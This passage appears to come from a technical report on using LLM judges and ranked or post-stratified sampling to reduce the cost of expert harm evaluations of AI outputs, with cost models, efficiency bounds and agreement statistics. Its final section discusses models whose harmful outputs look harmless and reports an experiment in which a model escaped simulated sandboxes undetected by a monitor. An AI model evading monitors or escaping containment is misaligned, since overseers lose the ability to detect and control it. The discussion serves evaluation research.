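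Statisticians have raised the same concern about RSS. Buchanan, Conquest and Courbois (2005), in *A cost analysis of ranked set sampling to estimate a population mean*, point out that RSS adds ranking costs to those of simple random sampling. *Estimation of the Location-Scale Parameters Based on Ranked Set Sampling* (2022) notes that if ranking were free, the surveyor could make the sets as large as accurate ranking allows. But RSS ranks many more items than it measures, so small ranking costs add up.

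Even with these costs, small sets aren't always best. Nahhas, Wolfe and Chen found in 2002 that under reasonable costs the best sets for RSS are generally larger than earlier work had suggested. In the reviewer example, with a correlation of 0.7 and ten minutes per transcript, the best set size in large samples is about five. If the reviewer needs only two minutes and ranks just as accurately, it rises to about twelve.

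LLM judges are far cheaper than human readers. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Divekar's shopping searches cost less than 2 cents each. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a frontier judge found all the top items in a ranking experiment for about 42 cents. Liu and colleagues ran their Mistral judge themselves, and 7,036 judgments took about half an hour of GPU time.

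Cost can still matter. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its cost. Transcripts of long agent tasks also cost more to process than short chat responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* warns that hidden reasoning and price changes can shift the ratio between judges' costs.

If an expert charges $100 an hour, a three-hour measurement costs $300. If an LLM judge also ranks five long transcripts for up to $1 per measurement, a budget of $30,000 covers just under 100 ranked measurements. At a correlation of 0.5, these are as informative as about 114 plain ones, after the small-sample penalty.

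The break-even argument therefore works well against human rankers but mostly fails against LLM judges, except when measurements are cheap. For example, if a crowdworker labels an output for 50 cents and the judge ranks a set for 5 cents, ranking helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.38, even in a large sample.

### A limit that applies even to free judgments

Dorner and colleagues give the sceptics an argument that doesn't depend on price. They consider yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an output is safe. Let b be the share of outputs that the expert would call safe, and let a be the share on which the judge agrees with the expert. They prove that

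if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5,

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. They also prove that no unbiased estimator can beat PPI with the best weight if it uses only a random sample of expert verdicts and any number of judge verdicts. PPI's efficiency is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), so the judge can at best halve the number of expert verdicts needed.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of outputs are harmful and the judge misclassifies 10% of all outputs. In the best case, the judge flags every harmful output and an equal number of harmless ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44 and the efficiency is at most 1.8. If the judge instead misses half of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags the same number of harmless ones, the efficiency is at most 1.25.

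Dorner and colleagues describe the condition a ≤ b as a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which can mislead when the verdicts are about safety. There, b is the share of outputs that are safe, so calling every output safe would be right for a share b of them. The condition only requires that the judge be no more accurate than that constant verdict. When harms are rare, the limit therefore applies to nearly every judge. If 1% of outputs are harmful, for example, it applies to a judge that is right 98.9% of the time.

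A high agreement rate between the judge and the expert doesn't guarantee that fewer careful measurements will be needed. If 10% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags a random 10%, it agrees with the expert on 82% of outputs and reports the right prevalence, but its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are harmful.

### Does the limit cover JPS?

The theorem applies directly to JPS if the expert and the ranker both give yes-or-no verdicts and the ranker breaks ties at random. The JPS mean is then an unbiased estimate that uses only the data the theorem allows: a random sample of expert verdicts, the ranker's verdicts on the same outputs, and the ranker's verdicts on the comparison outputs.

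Most rankers make finer distinctions than yes or no. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, but only for PPI. A short argument extends it to JPS as well. Let q be the probability that an output is safe, given everything the judge reports about it. The argument has four steps:

1. Once we know the judge's report, the remaining variance of the expert's verdict is q(1 − q).
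2. Someone who called the output safe with probability q would be right with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1 − 2q(1 − q). Suppose, as Dorner and colleagues do, that the average of this over all outputs is at most b. The average of q(1 − q) is then at least (1 − b)/2.
3. The total variance of the verdicts is b(1 − b). The share that remains is therefore at least 1/(2b), which is at least one half.
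4. If the ranker orders outputs by the judge's report, an output's rank tells us no more about its safety than the report does. Delta is therefore at most 0.5, and the large-sample efficiency of JPS is at most 2.

JPS with small sets falls well short of this limit. In the example where the judge flags every harmful output and an equal number of harmless ones, sets of five give an efficiency of 1.22, compared with 1.8 for unlimited scores.

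The limit doesn't apply to careful scores on a 0-to-10 scale, and it is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model being evaluated. Dorner and colleagues show that, for PPI, efficiency can reach at most 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and at most 8 if it makes a quarter as many. They expect such judges mainly where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where the model is weak.

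Random sampling is the most important assumption when harms are rare. Suppose again that 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags 2%, including all the harmful ones. With a random sample of expert verdicts, the efficiency can't exceed 1.98. It rises to 99 if the expert measures only flagged outputs, but this approach fails badly if the judge misses some harmful outputs. The theorem is therefore an argument against adding ranks or scores to a random sample, but not against concentrating measurements on suspicious outputs.

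### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the efficiency stayed below 2 unless a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses, the efficiency with GPT-4 as judge approached 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of fixed answers helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as judge on MMLU, the efficiency slightly exceeded 2 for the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

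Average gains can also hide differences between datasets. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with DSL, another method that corrects LLM labels with expert ones, on regressions using four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than estimates from a small number of expert labels alone. DSL did better than PPI overall, but its performance varied more across datasets.

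Liu and colleagues report larger gains on AttributedQA. With 50 human labels per system, using ten score groups gave an efficiency above 2 for 14 of the 19 systems. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because even the best system gave supported answers only 71% of the time, and a checker could easily be right more often than that. Checking whether a passage supports an answer is also easier than finding both the answer and the passage.

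The gains were smaller for the best systems. The three with the highest human ratings had efficiencies of 1.48, 1.74 and 1.83, and the top system's 1.48 was the lowest of all 19. This supports the sceptics, since a developer usually wants to evaluate its newest and strongest model.

### The cost of honest confidence intervals

A method can reduce error and still produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. This happened with Liu and colleagues' averaged quotas, which combine a pilot's results with the judge's confidence. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time. Coverage was 93.75% to 95.08% with quotas based on the judge's confidence alone, and fell as low as 75.24% with quotas learned entirely from the pilot.

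Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the averaged quotas' intervals were too narrow by a constant factor. They would have to be between 6% and 26% wider to reach 95% coverage. The averaged quotas' median error reduction of 7% narrows an interval by less than 4%, so widening the intervals that much could cancel the whole gain.

The intervals failed partly because the estimated standard errors were unreliable. Liu and colleagues also tested a way of combining the labels that kept both the estimate and its estimated variance unbiased, but its intervals contained the true value only 84.97% to 92.99% of the time. The variance estimates were right on average because a few very large ones offset many small ones, but the median estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. When they used the true variance instead, the intervals contained the true value 93.97% to 95.20% of the time.

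JPS doesn't learn quotas from a pilot, so it avoids the bias a pilot can introduce. But its standard errors can have the same problem when the rank strata are small, as in the nine-output example. In Liu and colleagues' test with 100 labels in ten groups, coverage was also poor without a pilot.

One advantage of a plain random sample is that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the binomial distribution gives confidence intervals that hold at any sample size, without assumptions about a judge. If none of 300 randomly chosen outputs is harmful, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs are harmful, because a rate of 1% would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. A regulator can check that calculation in a minute. An evaluator who uses JPS can still drop the ranks and report the interval from the random sample, but then the ranking does not reduce the number of careful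 measurements.

Better estimates of individual models don't always lead to better choices between models. Quotas based on the judge's confidence reduced the error for most AttributedQA systems, but they led to the wrong choice of best system more often than proportional quotas did. With 100 labels per system, the choice was wrong in 14.21% of trials instead of 10.10%. With 250 labels, it was wrong in 2.79% instead of 0.93%.

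### When even a small saving pays

Supporters of cheap judgments can accept all these limits and still recommend an LLM judge when measurements are expensive. An efficiency of 1.10 reduces the number of measurements needed from 100 to 91. If each measurement takes an expert three hours and costs $300, nine fewer measurements save 27 hours, or $2,700. The judging fees would be at most $91 if each set costs a dollar. If each measurement takes three days, the saving is 27 expert days.

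The sceptics can reply that someone also has to build, test and explain the ranking procedure. If that takes more than 27 hours at the expert's rate, the first evaluator in this example loses money. The developer can spread this cost over repeated evaluations by reusing the procedure. Liu and colleagues' cost formula similarly divides the cost of automatic scores among all the evaluations that use them.

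Additional measurements may also be unavailable at any price. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human experts assess models on executives' decision tasks, notes that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. An evaluator who has lost that access can't enlarge the old sample but could still rank the measured outputs against unmeasured ones from the same model.

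An evaluator who has a budget for both kinds of judgment must decide how to divide it. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best division for automatic scores. In their scheme, every output gets a cheap score, and the evaluator measures each one carefully with probability p. Let V be the variance of the careful measurements, M the mean squared difference between the cheap and careful scores, and c_s the cost of one cheap score. The best fixed probability is

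p = √[(c_s/c_m) × M/(V − M)].

This applies if M is less than c_m/(c_m + c_s) times V. Otherwise the cheap scores are too inaccurate to help, and the rule is to measure every output.

If M is half of V and a cheap score costs 1% as much as a measurement, p is 10%, so the evaluator scores ten outputs for each one measured. This gives the same precision as a plain random sample for about 60% of the cost. If scores were free and unlimited, it would take 50% of the random sample's cost.

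The rule assumes that the evaluator pays for a cheap score on every output, and its condition doesn't show whether to buy the scores at all. To beat a plain sample that uses no scores, their cost has to satisfy

c_s/c_m < (1 − √m)/(1 + √m), where m = M/V.

If the scores are rescaled using the straight line that best predicts the careful ones, m is 1 − ρ². To break even, a score can then cost at most 7% as much as a careful measurement at a correlation of 0.5, and 17% at 0.7. In JPS, the limits for reading one output were 4.5% and 10%, so JPS needs cheaper judgments.

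Angelopoulos and colleagues also let p vary between outputs. The evaluator measures each output with a probability proportional to the judge's expected error on it, and always measures it when that error is large enough. This helps most when the judge is accurate on some outputs and poor on others, but the evaluator must be able to tell which are which.

They tested the method by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. With settings learned from comparisons between other models, the method reached a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of the usual budget. But the "careful" verdicts in that test were majority votes of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not human judgments, and the cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts.

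Without comparisons from other models, the evaluator has to learn the settings from fresh careful measurements. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the first 200 outputs for this, and the improvements were smaller. On AttributedQA, where people supplied the labels, the method still beat careful measurement alone, but varying p between outputs was little better than using the best fixed p.

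## How much of the gain survives when rankers make mistakes

With sets of five, a perfect ranker can make each careful measurement as informative as 2.77 measurements without ranking, at least in large samples of normally distributed scores. Real rankers judge harm from a quick reading and sometimes get the order wrong. Adding ranks or scores to a random sample requires these readings to track the careful measurements reasonably closely. Measuring mostly suspicious outputs has the stricter requirement that few harmful outputs look innocent. Sceptics doubt that the readings are good enough for either method.

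### A model of ranking errors

The usual model, which goes back to Dell and Clutter in 1972, assumes that the ranker sees the true value plus noise. If an output has the careful score y, the ranker's impression of it is

x = y + e,

where e is a random error with mean zero and variance τ², unrelated to y. The ranker then orders the set by x. If the careful scores have variance σ², the squared correlation between impression and careful score is

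ρ² = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

For normal variables and sets of five, delta is then 0.64ρ², as in the comparison of ranks with scores. It shrinks with the square of the correlation because it is an average of squared distances, each of which is multiplied by ρ. For example, outputs with rank 5 score on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean with a perfect ranker, but only 0.58 with a correlation of 0.5.

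The table shows how ranking mistakes affect the gain for sets of five. "Surviving gain" compares the large-sample gain with a perfect ranker's. The last two columns use Dastbaravarde and colleagues' formula for small samples.

| Correlation ρ | Noise variance / score variance | Delta | Large-sample efficiency | Surviving gain | Efficiency at n = 100 | Efficiency at n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
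| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 2.77 | 100% | 2.65 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 2.07 | 61% | 1.99 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 1.46 | 26% | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 11% | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 3% | 1.02 | 0.82 |

The gain falls much faster than the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, about 40% of the gain is lost. At 0.7, where the noise varies about as much as the scores do, a quarter of the gain is left, or almost none if there are only ten measurements.

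The squared correlation also matters for other distributions, as long as the expected careful score rises linearly with the impression. Delta is then ρ² times the delta for perfectly ranked impressions, which can't exceed (H − 1)/(H + 1). With a correlation of 0.5, the large-sample efficiency for any such population is therefore at most 1.20 with sets of five, and at most 1.33 however large the sets are.

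### A test on body fat

Wang and colleagues tested imperfect ranking on data from 252 men with body-fat percentages determined by underwater weighing. They treated the 252 men as the population and estimated their mean body fat from small samples. For each observation, they drew five men, ranked them by an easier measurement, and recorded the body fat of one chosen at random. They ran 20,000 repetitions for each combination of four ranking variables and nine sample sizes.

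Stronger correlations gave larger gains, and JPS beat the plain average unless the correlation was weak. The isotonic estimator, which forces the stratum means into order, did better than the basic one throughout, especially in small samples. For comparison, these are the efficiencies that the normal model predicts for the basic estimator:

| Ranking variable | Correlation with body fat | n = 10 | n = 50 | Large samples |
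| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdomen circumference | 0.81 | 1.12 | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| Chest circumference | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Weight | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Neck circumference | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.18 |

The body-fat test used rankings based on a tape measure, which makes the same kind of error every time. It doesn't cover the errors of a person reading transcripts, who may also get tired or change standards.

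### Several rankers, and rankers who are unsure

One remedy for noisy rankings is to collect more of them and split each careful score between the rank strata, as for a single ranker who is unsure. If p_ih is the share of rankers who give output i rank h, the mean for stratum h is

(y₁p₁h + … + y_n p_nh) / (p₁h + … + p_nh),

and the estimate is the plain average of the H means.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with two human rankers and 20 groups of three mammal species. The rankers didn't know the quantity of interest, brain weight adjusted for body weight, and ordered each group by how clever they thought the animals were. With three measured species, the efficiency relative to the plain average was 1.07. It rose to 1.25 with nine and 1.52 with 18, or 1.56 with the isotonic estimator. This is encouraging, since the rankers had only a vague proxy. But the test didn't include a comparison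 with one ranker working alone, so it doesn't show how much the second ranker contributed.

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when rankers can admit uncertainty, using the page counts of 300 master's theses. In an earlier study, two people had judged the thickness of theses on a library shelf and made mistakes when forced to rank volumes that looked the same. Wang and colleagues simulated a ranker who compares a thesis with nine others and declares a tie when two theses differ by ten pages or less. If four are shorter, three are longer and two are tied, the thesis could have rank 5, 6 or 7, and each rank gets a probability of one third. They found that allowing ties improved the estimate. An evaluator could likewise let a reviewer call two harmless transcripts equal instead of demanding a guess.

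Rankers also differ in skill. *Analysis of Ordinal Populations from Judgment Post-Stratification* (Alvandi and Hatefi, 2021) weights each ranker by the size of the correlation between the ranking variable and the careful measurements. The weights ignore the correlation's sign, so an evaluator would first have to reverse any ranking that correlates negatively with the measurements.

Giving rankers equal votes can be worse than using the best one alone if another is much less accurate. *Generalized Isotonized Mean Estimators for Judgment Post-stratification with Multiple Rankers* simulates two rankers with correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 and independent errors. With 150 measurements and sets of four, equal votes gave an efficiency of 1.44. The single-ranker formula gives about 1.55 for the better ranker alone. Choosing weights to minimise the estimated variance gave 1.53.

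In small samples, though, the weights are hard to estimate. The same paper applies the methods to the heights of 396 trees, again with one good simulated ranker and one poor one. With six measured trees, equal votes had an efficiency of 1.13 and estimated weights had 1.00. Even with 24 trees, equal votes did better, with 1.30 compared to 1.23. An evaluator with few careful measurements should probably leave out a ranker known to be poor and give the rest equal votes.

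### Why rankers who share an error add little

Suppose m rankers are equally good and their errors have a correlation of c with each other. The average of their impressions has a noise variance of

τ²[1 + (m − 1)c]/m.

If the errors are independent, c is 0 and the noise shrinks towards zero as rankers are added. Otherwise it never falls below cτ². For example, if every ranker mistakes a polite but dangerous answer for a safe one, adding more rankers like them won't correct the mistake. The table gives large-sample efficiencies for sets of five when each ranker's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with the careful score and the panel orders outputs by its average impression.

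| Number of rankers | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 | Errors correlated at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 1.92 | 1.52 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 2.77 | 1.66 | 1.41 |

Studies of LLM judges have found correlations in about this range. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the same formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 for ten judges choosing between pairs of responses, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

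Using judges from different developers helps in some cases. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that neither model family nor prompt style explained most of the shared errors. These studies looked at right-or-wrong verdicts, mostly on questions unrelated to harm, so their figures are only a rough guide to c.

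A human ranker and an LLM judge may make less similar mistakes than two LLM judges do. If so, adding a human to a panel of LLM judges would be worthwhile even if the human ranked no better than they do.

### Ranking outputs to the same prompt

An evaluator could generate four more responses to each measured output's prompt instead of drawing the comparison outputs from everything the model produced. Five answers to the same question are easier to compare.

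The estimate stays unbiased. For any prompt, the five responses come from the same distribution, so under blind ranking the measured one is equally likely to get each rank. Each rank stratum therefore has the same expected mix of prompts, so equal weights are still correct.

For the same reason, the ranks can't reveal that the sample contains too many dangerous prompts. They reduce only the variance among responses to the same prompt. If a share b of the total variance lies between prompts, then for normal variables and sets of five,

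delta = 0.64(1 − b)ρ²,

where ρ is now the correlation between impression and careful score among responses to one prompt. If half the variance lies between prompts, even a perfect ranker achieves an efficiency of only 1.47, instead of 2.77.

The value of b depends heavily on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in output quality to prompts and 11% to repeated sampling from the same model. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4% and 34%. If we exclude differences between models, prompts account for roughly 78% of the variance in quality and 11% of the variance in the number of ideas. Perfect ranking within prompts would have an efficiency of about 1.17 for quality and 2.31 for the number of ideas. In Landesberg's chatbot data, where prompts explained 74% of the variance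 in the judge's scores, the efficiency would be about 1.20.

Harm is probably like quality in this respect, because most prompts give a model little opportunity to do harm. Within-prompt ranking would work better for a narrower question, such as how harmful a model's responses are to a few hundred dangerous requests.

Ranking within prompts could still do better if rankers were much more accurate there. With b at one half, the within-prompt correlation has to be 1.41 times the ordinary one, for example 0.71 instead of 0.50. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared LLM and human preferences between replies to the same hateful post and between replies to different ones. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. For coherence, the highest kappa was 0.245 for the same post and 0.059 for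 different posts. For aggressiveness, the quality closest to harm, the figures were 0.159 and 0.130. The improvement for aggressiveness looks too small to make up for the lost variance, although agreement was so low in both situations that neither ranking would help much.

### How well people agree about harm

Even careful measurements are noisy, because two experts may score the same output differently and a ranker can't predict which one the evaluator will ask. Let R be the share of the variance in single-expert scores that reflects real differences between outputs. With sets of five, even a ranker who saw those differences perfectly would have a delta of only 0.64R.

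Estimates of R vary widely. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 responses for harm, and R was 0.85. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found an R of 0.27 when three experts rated responses about mental health. At these values of R, sets of five could have an efficiency of at most 2.20 for the chemical and biological responses and 1.21 for the mental-health ones. The mental-health experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreements reflected different clinical approaches more than carelessness.

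Adding experts would raise R but also make each careful measurement more expensive. The evaluator also has to decide whose judgment counts, and can't do that by ranking outputs.

Disagreements between neighbouring grades do little damage to a ranking. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that raters of harmfulness mostly disagreed about whether an output was harmless or mildly harmful, and almost never rated the same output at opposite ends of the scale. But in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), where 17 people rated each response, more than a fifth of the disagreements about one model, Pixtral 12B, were at the high end of the scale. Mistakes there do more damage, because a few severe outputs can account for most of the variance in harm scores.

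People also judge by appearances. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations that the human majority and the LLM majority labeled differently. Among other mistakes, the human annotators had flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, without applying the written definition of harm. Three LLMs given that definition agreed with each other more often than three people did. This doesn't show the LLMs were right, since they may share errors.

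### How well LLM judges rank harm

The FUSE specialists' scores provide a fairly direct test of a ranker. The framework's LLM judge had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the specialists' average on harm, which corresponds to an efficiency of about 1.34 for sets of five. With only 50 responses, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.77, and the efficiency from 1.13 to 1.61. The judge's harm scores averaged 18 points higher than the specialists', but a constant offset like this doesn't affect ranks or a regression estimate.

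Other judges do better on harm that is visible in the text. *Rating the Raters* (2026) scored 5,990 online comments for qualities such as insult and disrespect, and scores based on LLM ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with scores based on human ratings. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), six graduate students rated a model's responses to harmful requests, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.95 with GPT-4o's. The students read the same text as GPT-4o, but an expert who reruns code or checks chemistry may find harm that no reader would notice.

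Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, tested whether judges can tell harmful responses from ones that merely look harmful. By their definition, a harmful response has to be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. For each harmful request they collected four harmful responses and eight harmless ones:

- three safe responses, such as a refusal
- three unsafe responses to unrelated requests
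- a repetition of the request
- an empty promise, such as "Sure, here is a guide" with nothing after it

A judge got half credit for a request if it scored all four harmful responses above the safe ones, and full credit if it also scored them above the other five. Ties earned partial credit. The best of four widely used judge prompts, run with GPT-4o, averaged 0.75. Counting the words shared with a known harmful answer did better, at 0.82, but an evaluator of ordinary outputs would have no such answer to compare with.

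With all four prompts, the judge separated harmful responses from refusals more than 90% of the time. It had much more trouble with empty promises. Even when the prompt included an instruction to treat these as safe, the judge gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. A ranker with this weakness would often put an empty promise above working instructions. The credit score can't be converted into a correlation, because one misplaced response out of twelve can lose half the credit or all of it.

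The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its judgments. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. The judge assessed six models' responses to 400 test requests. The measured share of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.62 between prompts, and 0.47 when the judge model varied as well.

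Much of this variation might be harmless to a ranking. Suppose two prompts put responses in the same order of severity, but one flags the worst 13.3% and the other flags the worst 37.5%. Their kappa would be only 0.41. Zhang's data consist of yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show how much the prompts changed the order and how much they changed only the cutoff. They also don't show which prompt was most accurate, because no human labelled the responses.

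### Harms that judges miss

Two studies compared judges' verdicts with human labels and examined which way the judges erred. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sampled 200 responses to requests from three safety benchmarks, 100 that GPT-4o-mini had classified as unsafe and 100 as safe. Two of the researchers labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written them, then settled their disagreements.

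Human labellers marked 112 responses unsafe and 88 safe, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 93%. In 13 of its 14 errors, GPT-4o-mini called an unsafe response safe. Three other judges agreed with the human labels on between 82% and 91% of responses.

Lee, Moon and colleagues studied harder cases in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026). They trained small models to be safer using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. In November 2026 they reported a human audit of 200 responses from the end of two Llama-3.1-8B training runs. The sample deliberately included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but a second judge, Qwen3Guard, had flagged.

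Two annotators labelled the responses independently, and one annotator's label decided most disagreements. According to the final labels, ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

The ten cases are weak evidence about real harm, however. The annotators' overall kappa was 0.21, and the two annotators did not agree that any of the ten responses was harmful. These responses may be borderline, and the judges' verdicts may be as reasonable as the final labels. The audit also deliberately selected difficult responses, so the one-in-ten rate does not show how often frontier judges recognise harm in general.

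On WildGuardTest, an ordinary benchmark of human-labelled responses, Jev scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. In a set with four harmless responses, a harmful one would therefore rank first at least 80% of the time. Yet Jev confidently passed 30 of the benchmark's 267 harmful responses, and Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of the same 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three of those 30.

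A ranker can thus be good enough for JPS but risky for an evaluator who measures only suspicious outputs.

Judges don't always err towards leniency. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of conversations about suicide risk with clinicians' ratings. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o gave a rating of high potential for harm where the clinicians gave a rating of best practice.

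### From published figures to delta

Some of these studies report correlations, which the normal model can convert into a rough delta. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared judges' scores with experts'. The table assumes sets of five and large samples.

| Comparison | Correlation | Delta | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare review, lowest to highest | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.10 to 0.56 | 1.11 to 2.30 |
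| Healthcare review, median | 0.69 | 0.30 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o on the safety of counselling responses, from the same review | 0.48 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| FUSE, harm | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.34 |
| Offensive comments, *Rating the Raters* | 0.92 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| Responses rated by students, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.58 | 2.12 to 2.36 |

For harm that takes an expert to assess, the FUSE and counselling figures seem the most relevant, and they suggest a delta of 0.15 to 0.25. This may be too high, because harm scores are usually skewed. In the invented population where 70% of outputs score 0 and 3% score 9, a perfect ranker had a delta of 0.32 instead of 0.64. If the judge's impressions are skewed in the same way, the same correlations give a delta of about 0.07 to 0.13 and an efficiency of 1.08 to 1.14. A developer planning to rank outputs by harm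 might reasonably expect an efficiency between 1.1 and 1.3, unless a pilot gives a better figure.

A JPS ranker has to order individual outputs, often in a single attempt, so correlations between averages can make it look better than it is. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harms to disabled people, four raters ordered the categories of harmful prompts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. They agreed much less on whether individual responses were harmful, with an average kappa of 0.31. *UtilityBench* (2026) found that human and LLM rankings of potential harms agreed more closely as more judgments went into each ranking.

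Agreement rates can't go into the table. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with clinical experts on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so the judge could agree often just by calling most of them harmful.

Kappa is more useful because it equals the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts if both flag the same share of outputs. In that case, delta is the squared correlation times the delta of a perfect ranker at the same prevalence. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and human annotators. With sets of five and ties broken at random, a kappa this high would give an efficiency of 1.31 if 30% of outputs were harmful, 1.16 if 10% were, and 1.02 if 1% were.

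Even a true correlation applies only to the mix of outputs in the test. The judge had flagged half of the responses in Kumar and colleagues' sample, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.87 with the human labels. Unsafe responses made up 99% of those it flagged and 13% of those it passed. If both percentages stayed the same in a population where the judge flagged only 10% of responses, it would miss more than half of the unsafe ones, and the correlation would fall to 0.63. The efficiency of ranking sets of five by its verdicts would drop from 1.62 to 1.12.

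## Whether a gamed ranking biases the estimate or only wastes effort

The ranking errors considered so far were accidental. A model might also produce harmful outputs that look harmless, either because training rewarded it for appearing safe or because it is avoiding detection. A reviewer who already knows the careful scores or a developer who wants a lower estimate can also game the ranking. The damage depends mainly on whether the ranker can tell which output was measured.

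### Harmful outputs that look harmless

The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

In one of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor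 caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, a ranker who read only the action logs might well have put the undetected escapes near the bottom of a set.

Gaming the ranking doesn't bias the JPS estimate if the ranking is blind, since the measured output still has a 1/H chance of each rank. If harmful outputs look exactly like harmless ones, delta is 0, so the evaluator wastes the effort of ranking and loses a little precision in small samples.

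If harmful outputs always look milder than harmless ones, the estimate is as precise as it would be with a correct ranking. The variance formula of Dastbaravarde and colleagues uses the squared distance of each stratum mean from the overall mean, and reversing the ranks only changes which stratum has which mean. In the nine-output example, the stratum means would be 7, 3 and 1 instead of 1, 3 and 7, and their average would still be 3.67.

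The next table gives large-sample efficiencies when 10% of outputs are harmful and the ranker goes entirely by appearance.

| How the harmful outputs look | Pairs | Sets of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All worse than harmless ones | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| All milder than harmless ones | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Half worse, half milder | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| The same as harmless ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inconsistent appearances are therefore worse than consistently misleading ones. But a reversed ranking can still greatly increase the variance if evaluators measure mostly top-ranked outputs.

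### The bias from an unblinded ranking

Now suppose the ranker can tell which output was measured. Let q_r be the actual probability that a measured output gets rank r, and μ_r the mean careful score of the measured outputs that get it. Every measured output gets some rank, so the population mean is

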